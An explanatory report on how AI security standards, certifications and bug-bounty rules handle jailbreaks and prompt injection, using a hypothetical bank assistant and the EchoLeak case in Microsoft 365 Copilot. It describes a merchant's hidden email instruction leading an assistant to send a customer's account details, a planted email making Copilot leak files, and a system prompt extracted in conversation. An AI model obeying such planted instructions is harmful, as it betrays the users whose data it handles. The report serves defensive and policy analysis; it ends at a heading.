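# How security standards for AI systems treat jailbreaking, and what compliance with them shows

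## What a jailbreak is and what it means to comply with a security standard

A jailbreak is an input, usually from a system's own user, that makes an AI model produce output or take actions its developer set it to refuse, such as writing malware or giving instructions for making an illicit drug. Developers try to prevent this with guardrails, which are any measures meant to stop forbidden outputs or actions. They include training that teaches a model to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, and simple rules in the surrounding software. Security standards are documents that set out what a secure system, or an organisation that runs one, should have. Standards bodies, governments and industry groups write them. Suppliers cite them as evidence of security, and buyers who cannot test a model themselves often have little other evidence.

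A supplier complies with a standard when it meets the standard's requirements. These can range from writing a policy to attacking the model for weeks, and they may not cover jailbreaks.

### Why a language model can be talked out of its rules

A bank might let its customers chat with an assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant can look up accounts and read the emails in a customer's file. The bank gives it a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before every conversation. In this case, the instructions are to answer questions about accounts, reveal nothing about other customers, and refuse to help with fraud. The customer's question comes next, and if it concerns a disputed payment, the software adds the merchant's emails. The model receives all of this as one run of text and produces its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word).

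Conventional software keeps commands and data apart. Attackers used to get into databases by typing database commands into web forms, known as SQL injection, until programmers adopted queries that prevent the database from running a form's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that language models may never get such a fix, because they don't distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token. Developers can put markers around the merchant's email and train the model to distrust the text between them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such markers as useful engineering but not a hard boundary, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data,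 "if attainable," as an open research problem.

Better labels might not be enough because, as *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) illustrates with an email, the same message can be data in one context and carry an instruction in another. Suppose the merchant writes, "please send a copy of the last statement". If the customer has asked for a summary, the assistant should report that line. If she has asked the assistant to deal with the merchant's requests, the line becomes a task, which the bank's rules may forbid.

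A model learns to refuse harmful requests through training, which makes its refusals less reliable than a fixed rule in ordinary software. A bank's payment software, for example, may block transfers above £10,000, and no choice of words gets round that, because a line of code compares two numbers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as AI 100-2 E2025, describes the usual training sequence. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text, which gives it some abilities they want and some they do not. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on human ratings, which makes it more likely to refuse a harmful request. General training covers more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model can understand a request in a form it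 never learned to refuse. Its training to follow instructions can also conflict with its training to refuse.

Filters help, but many are also language models. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can fool these filters, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. In June 2026, NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt.

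### Three attacks on one assistant

NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks partly by what the attacker controls. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user and types the attack as a prompt. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack intended to get around restrictions on the model's output. In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to make the system act against its intended use. NIST describes these instructions as joining, and competing with, more trusted ones such as the system prompt. Indirect prompt injection needs no access to the chat window, because the attacker plants instructions in something the system will read later, such as a web page or an email, so that the system acts for the attacker and not the user.

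| Attack | Who attacks | Who usually suffers | What breaks | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Outsiders, and the bank's reputation | The restriction on outputs | A customer gets the assistant to write a phishing message, which it should refuse |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The bank | The priority of the bank's instructions over the customer's | A customer gets the assistant to use an internal tool meant for staff |
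| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | The user | The user's control over the assistant, and often her privacy | A dishonest merchant hides a line in an email; when the customer asks for a summary, the assistant sends the merchant her account details |

A real attack can fit more than one row. A customer who overrides the system prompt to get a forbidden answer, for example, fits two. Vassilev and colleagues list jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect prompt injection, because a jailbreak can arrive in a stranger's email as well as in a customer's message. "Jailbreak" therefore describes which protection fails, and "indirect" how the text arrives.

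The difference matters for defence. David C passes on the rule that a model processing material from some party should have only the privileges that party would have. An assistant that follows the rule cannot open the customer's account while it is reading the merchant's email. The rule does much less to prevent the phishing message, because writing text takes no special privileges. A supplier could satisfy every requirement on hidden instructions in documents without doing anything about what customers type.

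### Security failure or safety failure

Researchers and companies disagree about whether a jailbreak is a security breach or a safety problem. It seems like a security breach because someone who jailbreaks the bank's assistant defeats a protection, but the assistant then produces harmful text, which seems like a safety problem.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. Safety deals with unintended harm and security with deliberate attack, which includes jailbreaking. They compare this to protecting a message. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals random corruption, but an adversary who alters the message can recompute the checksum to match. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. By analogy, a model's good behavior with ordinary customers doesn't show that it can resist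 jailbreaking.

Intent gives a clear answer, but one that fits awkwardly with what security specialists normally protect. Lin and colleagues themselves define AI security as resilience that preserves confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a customer who gets a model to write a phishing message has stolen no data and interrupted no service. Calling this a loss of the model's integrity stretches the word. NIST's taxonomy reflects the same difficulty. It groups attacks on predictive AI under availability, integrity and privacy, but for generative AI it adds a fourth category, "misuse enablement", which includes jailbreaks.

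Other sources define jailbreaking in terms of harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI tests, treats a jailbreak as a way of evading a safety policy. The benchmark gives a system a hazardous request in its original form and again in an adversarial form, then measures how much the system's safety behaviour degrades. Lin and colleagues concede that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also counts malicious use under safety.

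The rules for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, show how companies distinguish jailbreaks from other flaws. Microsoft (2024) took the position that a jailbreak is a technique whose severity depends on its consequences. Under Microsoft's classification for AI systems, a prompt injection that takes another user's data without requiring that user to click anything is critical. Harmful content gets no severity rating, only a decision on whether it is in scope for investigation. Google excluded jailbreaks and prompt injections as such from the AI bounty it launched in October 2025 and offered its top reward for attacks that change a victim's account or data, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain that Google wants complaints about content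 to go through the product's own feedback tool because it records the context and model version that safety teams need for retraining. OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty specifically for safety, but it also excludes jailbreaks, apart from private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risk. The public programme does accept reports of third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent, provided the attack works at least half the time.

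By contrast, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a universal jailbreak, one method that defeats the guardrails across many topics, as a vulnerability, and the company offered up to $25,000 for one. Anthropic continues the search on deployed models through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The companies differ less than this suggests, because Anthropic's first offer concerned jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's private campaigns cover some of the same risks. In practice, these companies seem to use their security processes when an attack reaches somebody else's data or when the possible harm is grave enough.

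*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that only 16% of vendors specify which AI flaws their disclosure policies cover. Another 44% leave AI out of their policies, and 39% either dismiss reports about AI or have no channel for them. Yet most of the real incidents in the study involved content safety.

Agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions, are making the distinction less clear. If the bank's assistant can issue refunds, a jailbreak may get an attacker money rather than just text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, concludes that jailbreaking has moved from a problem of model output to one of systems security. An agent can give a harmless final reply while its memory or its use of tools remains compromised, so a test that grades only replies would pass it.

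Whether a problem is labelled security or safety determines which document covers it. A bank that asks its supplier for a security certificate may receive one that covers access control, logging and data theft but leaves forbidden content to a separate policy on safety or responsible AI. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) rated existing catalogues of AI threats in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*. They rated two well-known ones, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists, as covering security but not content safety, and NIST's taxonomy as partly covering both. Cisco sells AI security products and gave its own framework full marks on every row, so the individual ratings deserve some caution. The bounties separate security from content safety in the same way.

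### Kinds of document, and who checks them

Some documents on AI security are binding and others are voluntary. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, for example, is a voluntary guide to good practice, and organisations can use as much of it as they like. NIST's taxonomy is also voluntary, with a footnote disclaiming any force of law. Voluntary documents can still shape binding ones, because drafters borrow from them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025), a project to adapt the agency's catalogue of security controls to AI, lists the taxonomy as its directly related publication.

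The formal committees of a standards body write guidance standards, such as ISO/IEC 27090, but these contain only advice, so an auditor cannot certify compliance with them. A certifiable standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, contains requirements that an auditor can check. ISO/IEC 42001 is also a management-system standard, so its requirements cover how an organisation runs its processes, not how its product behaves.

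A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the EU cites it in the Official Journal, a supplier that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding law. The draft prEN 18282 is a candidate for such citation. A law such as the EU AI Act binds suppliers whether or not a standard exists, but legislators tend to state general aims and leave the detail to standards.

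By the drafting convention of the international and European standards bodies, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, which a supplier can decline to follow and still comply. How much a requirement demands depends on what follows "shall", as three invented clauses show. A supplier could meet "The supplier shall consider the risk of jailbreaks" by holding a meeting and keeping minutes. It could meet "The supplier shall test for jailbreaks" by producing a test report, whatever the results. To meet "The supplier shall keep successful jailbreaks below 1% of attempts in the specified test", it would need a model that resists jailbreaks in that test.

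Conformity assessment is the procedure for establishing whether a supplier has met the requirements. In a self-declaration, the supplier assesses itself and signs a statement that it complies. In an outside audit, an independent certification body examines the evidence and issues a certificate. In accreditation, a national body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, assesses whether a certification body is competent and impartial. Companies without accreditation can also sell certificates, and a buyer may not notice the difference. Accreditation covers only an auditor's ability to audit against a given standard, so if that standard concerns management processes, an accredited auditor may never have tried to jailbreak a model.

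### Five questions to put to any standard

Five questions establish how much a supplier's compliance reveals about jailbreaks.

1. Does the document name jailbreaks? Phrases such as "adversarial inputs" or "robustness" leave the supplier and the auditor to decide whether jailbreaks count, and "prompt injection" may mean only the indirect kind.

2. Does it require attack testing? Without such a requirement, a supplier can install a filter that nobody has ever attacked. The usual method is red teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker and search for failures. A fixed list of old attacks is a weak substitute: Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often look powerful and then quickly fail against attacks their designers had not foreseen.

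3. Does it set a pass mark? The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the forbidden result. Without a maximum rate, a supplier can record 40%, accept the risk in writing and comply. Low rates need care as well. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so an attack that works 5% of the time succeeds at least once in 50 tries with a probability of about 92%.

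4. Who tests? The supplier knows the system best and has the most to lose from a bad result. Outsiders may get too little time or access. Vassilev and colleagues caution that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, more resources or better luck would find.

5. When must the test be repeated? A test measures a model's vulnerability at one moment, and the result can go stale when somebody invents a new attack or when the developer trains the model further. The bank's supplier might replace the model behind the assistant several times while a single certificate remains valid.

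## ISO certificates: what ISO/IEC 42001 and 27001 audit, and what ISO/IEC 27090 adds

The bank's supplier might answer questions about its assistant's security with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published this standard in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes it as the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, objectives and processes for developing, providing or using AI. CEN, a European standards body, approved the text unchanged in March 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), though this approval alone doesn't make it a harmonised standard.

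### How a supplier gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The supplier starts with a scope statement, which defines the parts of the company and the AI systems that its management system covers. The scope can include the bank's assistant and leave out a coding tool. "Organization" then means only the part of the company within the scope, according to a note to the definitions in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024), a national edition identical to the ISO/IEC standard.

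The supplier then carries out a risk assessment, listing what could go wrong with its AI and estimating how likely and how serious each problem is. An impact assessment covers the effects on individuals, groups and society. The standard leaves the method to the supplier and, according to its introduction, avoids specific guidance on management processes.

Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives, which range from AI policies to relationships with third parties. As the consultancy RiskProfs explains, a supplier selects the controls that apply to its risks, justifies any it excludes and records these decisions in a Statement of Applicability. Its managers must also approve the risk treatment plan and accept any remaining risk, which can include the risk that some jailbreaks will succeed.

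Once the management system is running, the supplier audits itself, its senior managers review the results, and it hires a certification body. In stage 1 of the certification audit, the auditors mostly read documents and judge whether the supplier is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the supplier does what its documents describe. If the supplier fails to meet a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity, which the supplier has to correct. Certificates typically last three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year.

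### What the auditors must know

In July 2025, ISO and IEC added AI-specific rules, ISO/IEC 42006, to the general rules that certification bodies use to audit management systems. The opening clauses of *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025) require each auditor to have at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and at least ten audit days or three management-system audits in the last five years. Until the end of 2027, audit team leaders can count audits against ISO/IEC 27001, the older information-security standard, in place of AI audits.

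An audit team must collectively understand machine learning, know every control in Annex A and, "if applicable", know about data and information security. The required skills don't include attacking a model. ISO (2025) attributes the need for specialist auditors to challenges in "ethics, data quality, risk, and transparency", a list that omits security.

A certification body can't act as a consultant to its client on AI management or information security, carry out the client's internal audits, or recommend specific solutions. An auditor who noticed a weak filter could record the weakness but not suggest a better filter. These independence rules prevent auditors from auditing their own work, but they also mean the supplier has to get help with its guardrails elsewhere.

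Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or records of how well its controls work. A supplier might well want to withhold its red-team reports. The certification body decides whether it can audit adequately without them, and if it can't, the audit has to wait.

The certificate must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability behind it, so a buyer can ask for that document. It must also state that it does not authorise labelling products, processes or services, so the supplier can't put a certification mark on the assistant itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise interprets such certificates as attesting to a documented, audited process for dealing with AI risks, not to the safety, lawfulness or fairness of any particular system.

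### Where a jailbreak could appear in the evidence

A careful supplier could bring jailbreaks into almost every step of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit.

| Step | Where a jailbreak could appear | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The assistant that customers talk to is in scope | Whether the statement matches the business |
| Risk assessment | An entry for jailbreaks, with a likelihood and a consequence | The supplier's method and its record of using it |
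| Choice of controls | Refusal training, filters and attack tests before release | The reasons for including or excluding each control |
| Verification and validation | A red-team report with attack success rates | Whether the supplier followed its own test plan |
| Monitoring | Logs of attempted jailbreaks | Whether somebody reads the logs as planned |
| Management review | Test results in front of senior managers | Minutes and decisions |
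| Corrective action | An outsider's report of a jailbreak, and the fix | Whether the supplier looked for the cause and dealt with it |

The supplier decides how much goes in the middle column. Annex C of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests sources of risk, which the contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) groups under seven headings, from "complexity of environment" to "technology readiness". None of the headings refers to deliberate attack. The annex also lists "robustness", "safety" and "security" as possible objectives, but it is only informative, so it sets no requirements.

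Attack tests fit most naturally under control A.6.2.4, on verification and validation. According to Cyberday's *AI system verification and validation*, a software vendor's paraphrase of the control, an organisation must document its procedures and specify how and when to use them. The supplier still chooses the tests and decides what result counts as a pass. It could test only whether the assistant answers ordinary questions about accounts correctly. The standard's guidance on monitoring gives suppliers similar discretion. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, runs a guide to AI threats called the AI Exchange. A Japanese edition of part of it, *使用による脅威*, rates the monitoring guidance as complete but highly abstract.

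No step in the audit requires the auditor to attack the model. An auditor who wants to know about jailbreaks reads the supplier's red-team report, if there is one. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) shows how a thorough supplier could run red teaming as part of operations, report the results in performance evaluation, and handle successful attacks through corrective action. The review argues that this turns adversarial testing into "certification-grade evidence". That seems right, but another supplier could get the same certificate by doing much less.

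*CEDAR-42001* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 assigns no security levels to a system's components and does not certify the security of a deployed system. It proposes adding a technical assessment to these audits for AI that controls physical machines. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that the standard covers whether management processes exist but not how well staff understand what they are managing.

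### ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2

Many suppliers also hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. It covers an information-security management system, which ISO describes as a way to manage risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Certification works much as it does for ISO/IEC 42001, with a scope, a risk assessment, a Statement of Applicability, a two-stage audit and yearly checks, but the list of controls is different. The 2022 edition has 93 controls, including ones for managing technical vulnerabilities and for security testing during development. Microsoft, for example, has an accredited body audit its Azure cloud against the standard once a year.

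These controls apply to an AI system as to any other software, but they give little help with attacks particular to AI. OWASP's AI Exchange finds that the logging and monitoring controls in ISO/IEC 27002, the companion guidance, contain no details on the patterns such attacks produce. ISO/IEC 27001's focus on data also affects which attacks a supplier is likely to consider. The dishonest merchant who gets the assistant to send him a customer's account details has breached confidentiality, so his attack belongs in the risk assessment. The customer who gets the assistant to write a phishing message has taken no data, so a supplier could easily leave his attack out of the assessment.

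A SOC 2 report, common in the United States, is an accounting firm's opinion, not a certificate. The supplier describes its system and the controls it has chosen, and the accountants judge these against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and it can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and the integrity of processing. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

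The criteria mention penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break in, as one way for a company to evaluate its controls, but don't require it. If the supplier lists quarterly red teaming of the assistant as a control, the accountants check that it took place each quarter but don't repeat the attacks. A Type 2 report has one advantage over an ISO certificate for a buyer who wants to know about jailbreaks, because it describes how the accountants tested each control and what they found. The buyer can search the report for the assistant, though the report may not mention it.

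### What ISO/IEC 27090 adds

ISO/IEC 27090 deals directly with attacks on AI. ISO and IEC published it on 14 October 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute. Its stated aims are to help organisations understand the consequences of AI-specific security threats and to describe how to detect and mitigate those threats. It applies to organisations that develop AI and those that only use it.

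ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a consultancy's guide to the standard, outlines its structure. Clause 5 covers how ordinary information security applies to AI. Clause 6 describes how attackers can compromise an AI system, and clause 7 covers defences and how they interact with the threats and with each other. The annexes map attacks to stages of a system's life and to the assets at risk, describe AI versions of conventional attacks, and discuss federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. The standard spends about a page on each of at least a dozen threats, describing the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it.

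These threats include evasion and prompt injection. ISO27001security describes evasion as misleading an AI system with crafted inputs, and groups prompt injection with attacks on systems already in operation. OWASP's *Input threats* distinguishes the two more clearly, defining evasion as bypassing a system's decisions and prompt injection as manipulating the behaviour of generative AI. A thief who disguises a payment so that the bank's fraud detector passes it is using evasion, while the merchant with the hidden line in his email is using prompt injection. OWASP reports that the AI Exchange contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, so OWASP's definitions are a reasonable guide to the ISO text, though they don't settle what it means.

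ISO27001security's examples of the threats ISO/IEC 27090 covers don't include jailbreaking. A jailbreak would fit under prompt injection as OWASP defines it, and arguably under evasion too. But a supplier could follow the standard and still focus mostly on hidden instructions in documents rather than on jailbreaks.

ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance, so a supplier can't be certified against it. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), it also creates no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act or with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A supplier can therefore advertise "alignment" with the standard without any outside check.

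The advice in ISO/IEC 27090 can still become part of an audit, because ISO/IEC 42001 allows an organisation to draw on other international standards when it designs its processes. If the bank's supplier writes the advice on prompt injection into its procedures, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can check whether staff follow them. This may be the main practical effect of ISO/IEC 27090, since the standard gives suppliers and auditors a common list of attacks to ask about.

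ISO27001security's main criticism of ISO/IEC 27090 is that it covers attacks that worry the owner of an AI system, but not threats to users or third parties, such as those from hackers and spammers who use AI to learn new techniques. This is one consultancy's view, but it is consistent with the standard's official scope, which covers threats "specific to artificial intelligence (AI) systems" and doesn't mention harm that users do with them. Such a scope leaves out much of what people use jailbreaks for. The merchant's email clearly falls within it, because the email makes the bank's own system act against the bank's customer. The phishing message fits less well, because its victims are strangers. NIST's taxonomy, by contrast, has a separate category for misuse. Some of ISO/IEC 27090's advice should still help against misuse, because a filter that screens prompts can catch both kinds of attack.

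Before ISO/IEC 27090 was published, the consultancy ISO27001security also complained in *AI security standard 27090* about how slowly ISO standards are developed. Work on this one began in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The consultancy says ISO standards usually take three years or more to agree, while AI security risks and controls change daily. It concedes that ISO improves its standards after the first edition.

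### The planned specifications on red teaming

ISO and IEC are also developing ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, a technical specification on red teaming for all types of AI system. ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* lists its planned contents, including terminology and guidance on how to identify risks and routes of attack, plan and carry out a red-team assessment, and report the findings. The committee registered the project in April 2025, and it was still listed at that first stage in March 2026.

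Part 8 covers systems that take text prompts and generate text, such as the bank's assistant. ISO describes it as containing both requirements and guidance, whereas the planned scope of Part 7 mentions only guidance. Part 8 will build on Part 7 and use red teaming to assess quality, which in this document includes safety. By June 2026 a working group had prepared a draft, but the project was still at the same early stage. According to the abstract, Part 8 will include methods for analysing and interpreting results, but the abstract doesn't mention a pass mark.

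These documents could make an ISO/IEC 42001 audit more informative without changing the standard. Suppliers and auditors currently have no ISO method for red teaming a language model, so a supplier that says it red-teamed its model may have spent an afternoon on it or several months. With a published method, an auditor could at least ask which steps the supplier skipped.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot and EchoLeak

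Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs and can draw on a user's emails and files. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) announced on 25 March 2025 that Copilot and Copilot Chat had obtained the certificate. The auditor was Mastermind, a certification body accredited by the International Accreditation Service.

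In June 2025, Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, disclosed EchoLeak, an indirect prompt injection flaw in Copilot. An attacker could send an employee an email with instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could leak information from the employee's other messages and files to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for such instructions. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

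Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in May. Microsoft announced the product's certificate after receiving the report but before fixing the flaw.

The certificate covered the product that EchoLeak affected, but it did not certify that the product was free of such flaws. Bell says it confirms that an independent third party validated that Microsoft had applied the framework and capabilities needed to manage Copilot's risks. According to Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*, customers may use the certificate in their own compliance assessments but must hire an assessor for their own controls and implementation of Copilot. Mastermind did this first audit before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, so its rules on auditors' experience didn't yet apply.

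The second audit came in March 2026, nine months after the disclosure. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that the auditors found no nonconformities and suggested no improvements. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* identifies it as a surveillance audit, which fits the usual three-year cycle, although the Help Net Security article calls it a recertification. The scope had grown to include Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents.

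An ISO/IEC 42001 audit can find no nonconformities soon after a critical flaw, because a nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement and the standard does not require a product without flaws. If Microsoft recorded Aim Labs' report, assigned someone to fix the flaw and looked for the cause, EchoLeak would count as evidence that the management system worked. An auditor might still ask why the fix took about four months, though the answer would depend on deadlines that Microsoft sets for itself. Help Net Security's account of the audit doesn't mention EchoLeak, but customers can look for it in the audit reports on Microsoft's Service Trust Portal.

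### Auditing processes or testing behaviour

One argument for management-system certificates is that they make someone responsible for finding and fixing flaws like EchoLeak. According to ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation that conforms to it can generate evidence of "its responsibility and accountability". This has some value in an industry where many vendors dismiss reports about AI flaws or have no channel for them. A supplier with a working management system has to deal with problems it learns about and keep records that next year's auditor can ask to see. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* adds that a red-team programme inside such a system can continue through changes of staff, suppliers and products.

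Attack tests also go out of date. Between Copilot's first two audits, Microsoft made GPT-5 the default model and added Anthropic's Claude models as an option. A red-team report on the March 2025 version would have revealed little about the March 2026 version. A process that requires new tests whenever the model changes would have covered both, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require such a process, so this supports the case for good management systems more than the case for the certificate.

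Critics object that buyers treat the certificate as evidence about the product. *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable* (Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that passes a company's security review with all the necessary certificates from its vendor. Weeks later, an employee extracts its entire system prompt through casual conversation. Singh, a qualified ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor, calls for a shift from reviewing policies to stress-testing behaviour. EchoLeak shows that a real product can also be certified and vulnerable at the same time.

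*Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports interviews with fifteen people in industry, one of whom considered the format of current ISO standards insufficient for evaluating AI systems. The interviews also describe how companies that can't verify their vendors' security can't assure their own clients either. Fifteen interviews don't show how common these views are, but the bank could face the same problem. It may have three certificates from its supplier and still not know how often a determined customer can jailbreak the assistant.

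The critics have the stronger argument about what a certificate shows about jailbreaks, since a supplier can get one without measuring an attack success rate. Their remedy can work alongside process audits. ISO/IEC 42006 allows an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to form part of a wider product certification scheme, which could add attack tests, and private certificates such as AIUC-1 already require these tests. Meanwhile, the bank can ask its supplier for the Statement of Applicability, the latest red-team report, and the date of the supplier's last change to the model.

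## ETSI EN 304 223: Europe's baseline security standard for AI

EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), requires a security test before release. A supplier can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without ever having run such a test on its assistant. EN 304 223 also requires developers to warn customers about threats they can't fix, but it doesn't mention jailbreaks or limit how often an attack may succeed.

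### From a British code to a European standard

The standard grew out of the UK government's voluntary Code of Practice on AI cyber security. The trade association techUK wrote in January 2026, in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, that the government consulted on the Code internationally in 2024 and that the ETSI standard builds on the Code and on secure-development guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. ETSI's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code".

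ETSI first published its version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, under the title *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI (2025) breaks the specification's 13 principles down into 72 trackable provisions, grouped into five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life.

ETSI then put the text through the procedure for a full European Standard. National standards organisations formally reviewed and approved this version, unlike the earlier one, according to CADE, a civil-society project. Their review ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted the standard on the day it ended. ETSI published it as EN 304 223, version 2.1.1 (ETSI, 2025), the same month.

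The European Standard barely changed the specification's provisions, but it did change the status of the outside references. The specification listed 21 outside documents as "necessary" for applying it, including the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks. An assessor who wanted to argue that the specification covered jailbreaks could at least have cited that taxonomy. EN 304 223 makes the outside documents informative, so conforming to the standard doesn't require them.

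### What the provisions require

The word "jailbreak" doesn't occur in EN 304 223. The standard mentions indirect prompt injection once, as an example of how AI differs from traditional software, in an introduction that sets no requirements. It defines an "adversarial attack" as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. This includes jailbreaks, because a forbidden answer is an outcome the developer did not intend. The standard also defines guardrails, but mentions them in only one provision, which merely recommends that developers document them.

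Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 only recommend. Provision 5.1.2-2, which comes closest to prohibiting jailbreaks, requires developers and operators to design and build AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Unlike most of the standard, this provision concerns how the system behaves, but it does not define a measure for "withstand". The word could mean that no attack ever succeeds, in which case every current language model fails, or only that the developer put up some resistance, in which case a filter that stops half of all attempts might be enough.

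Provision 5.1.3-1 requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage risks. It recommends that their threat modelling (working out who might attack a system, and how) address attacks specific to AI, "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". Data poisoning corrupts a model's training data, while model inversion and membership inference extract information about that data. None of the three is a form of jailbreaking. The words "such as" allow for other attacks, including jailbreaks, but a supplier could cover only the three named and argue that it had followed the recommendation.

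Other provisions deal with the risk that remains. Under 5.1.3-1.3, operators choose controls based on several considerations, including cost and their "corporate risk tolerance". ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the companion report TR 104 128, gives the example of a company that might rate indirect prompt injection as a high risk in a recruitment chatbot and a low risk in one that summarises internal documents. Provision 5.1.3-4 recommends continuous monitoring and adds that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. This is realistic, and a supplier can also cite it when an assessor objects to a jailbreak.

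When a developer identifies a threat it can't resolve, provision 5.1.3-2 requires it to inform the system's operators, who must inform end-users. The standard recommends, but doesn't require, that the notice describe the risk in detail and suggest what to do about it. Such a notice makes sense for indirect prompt injection, because a warned user could, for example, avoid uploading documents from strangers. But if a bank sent its customers a detailed description of an unfixed jailbreak, it would help some of them use it.

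Provision 5.2.2-4 requires developers and operators to publish a "clear and accessible" vulnerability disclosure policy. It doesn't specify which flaws the policy must cover, so a policy that excluded jailbreaks, as some companies' bug bounties do, could still meet the requirement.

The six provisions on testing are weaker than they first appear:

- **5.2.5-1** requires developers to test everything they release "as part of a security assessment process". It doesn't list any attacks or say how hard the testers should try.
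- **5.2.5-2** requires operators to test the system before they deploy it, with the developer's support.
- **5.2.5-2.1** recommends independent testers with skills relevant to AI.
- **5.2.5-3** recommends that developers share their findings with operators.
- **5.2.5-4** recommends checking that outputs don't let anyone reverse-engineer the model or its training data.
- **5.2.5-4.1** recommends checking that outputs don't give users "unintended influence over the system".

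The last of these describes a jailbreak fairly well, but it is only a recommendation. Provision 5.4.1-2 also only recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, and the standard doesn't define "major". An assessor could argue that an updated model is a new release, which 5.2.5-1 requires the developer to test. A supplier could reply that this reading would make the separate recommendation on updates pointless.

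Monitoring has a similar gap. Provision 5.4.2-1 requires operators to log user and system actions, but 5.4.2-2 only recommends that they analyse the logs. A bank could therefore log every attempted jailbreak, never look at the logs, and comply with both.

### A chatbot with a known jailbreak

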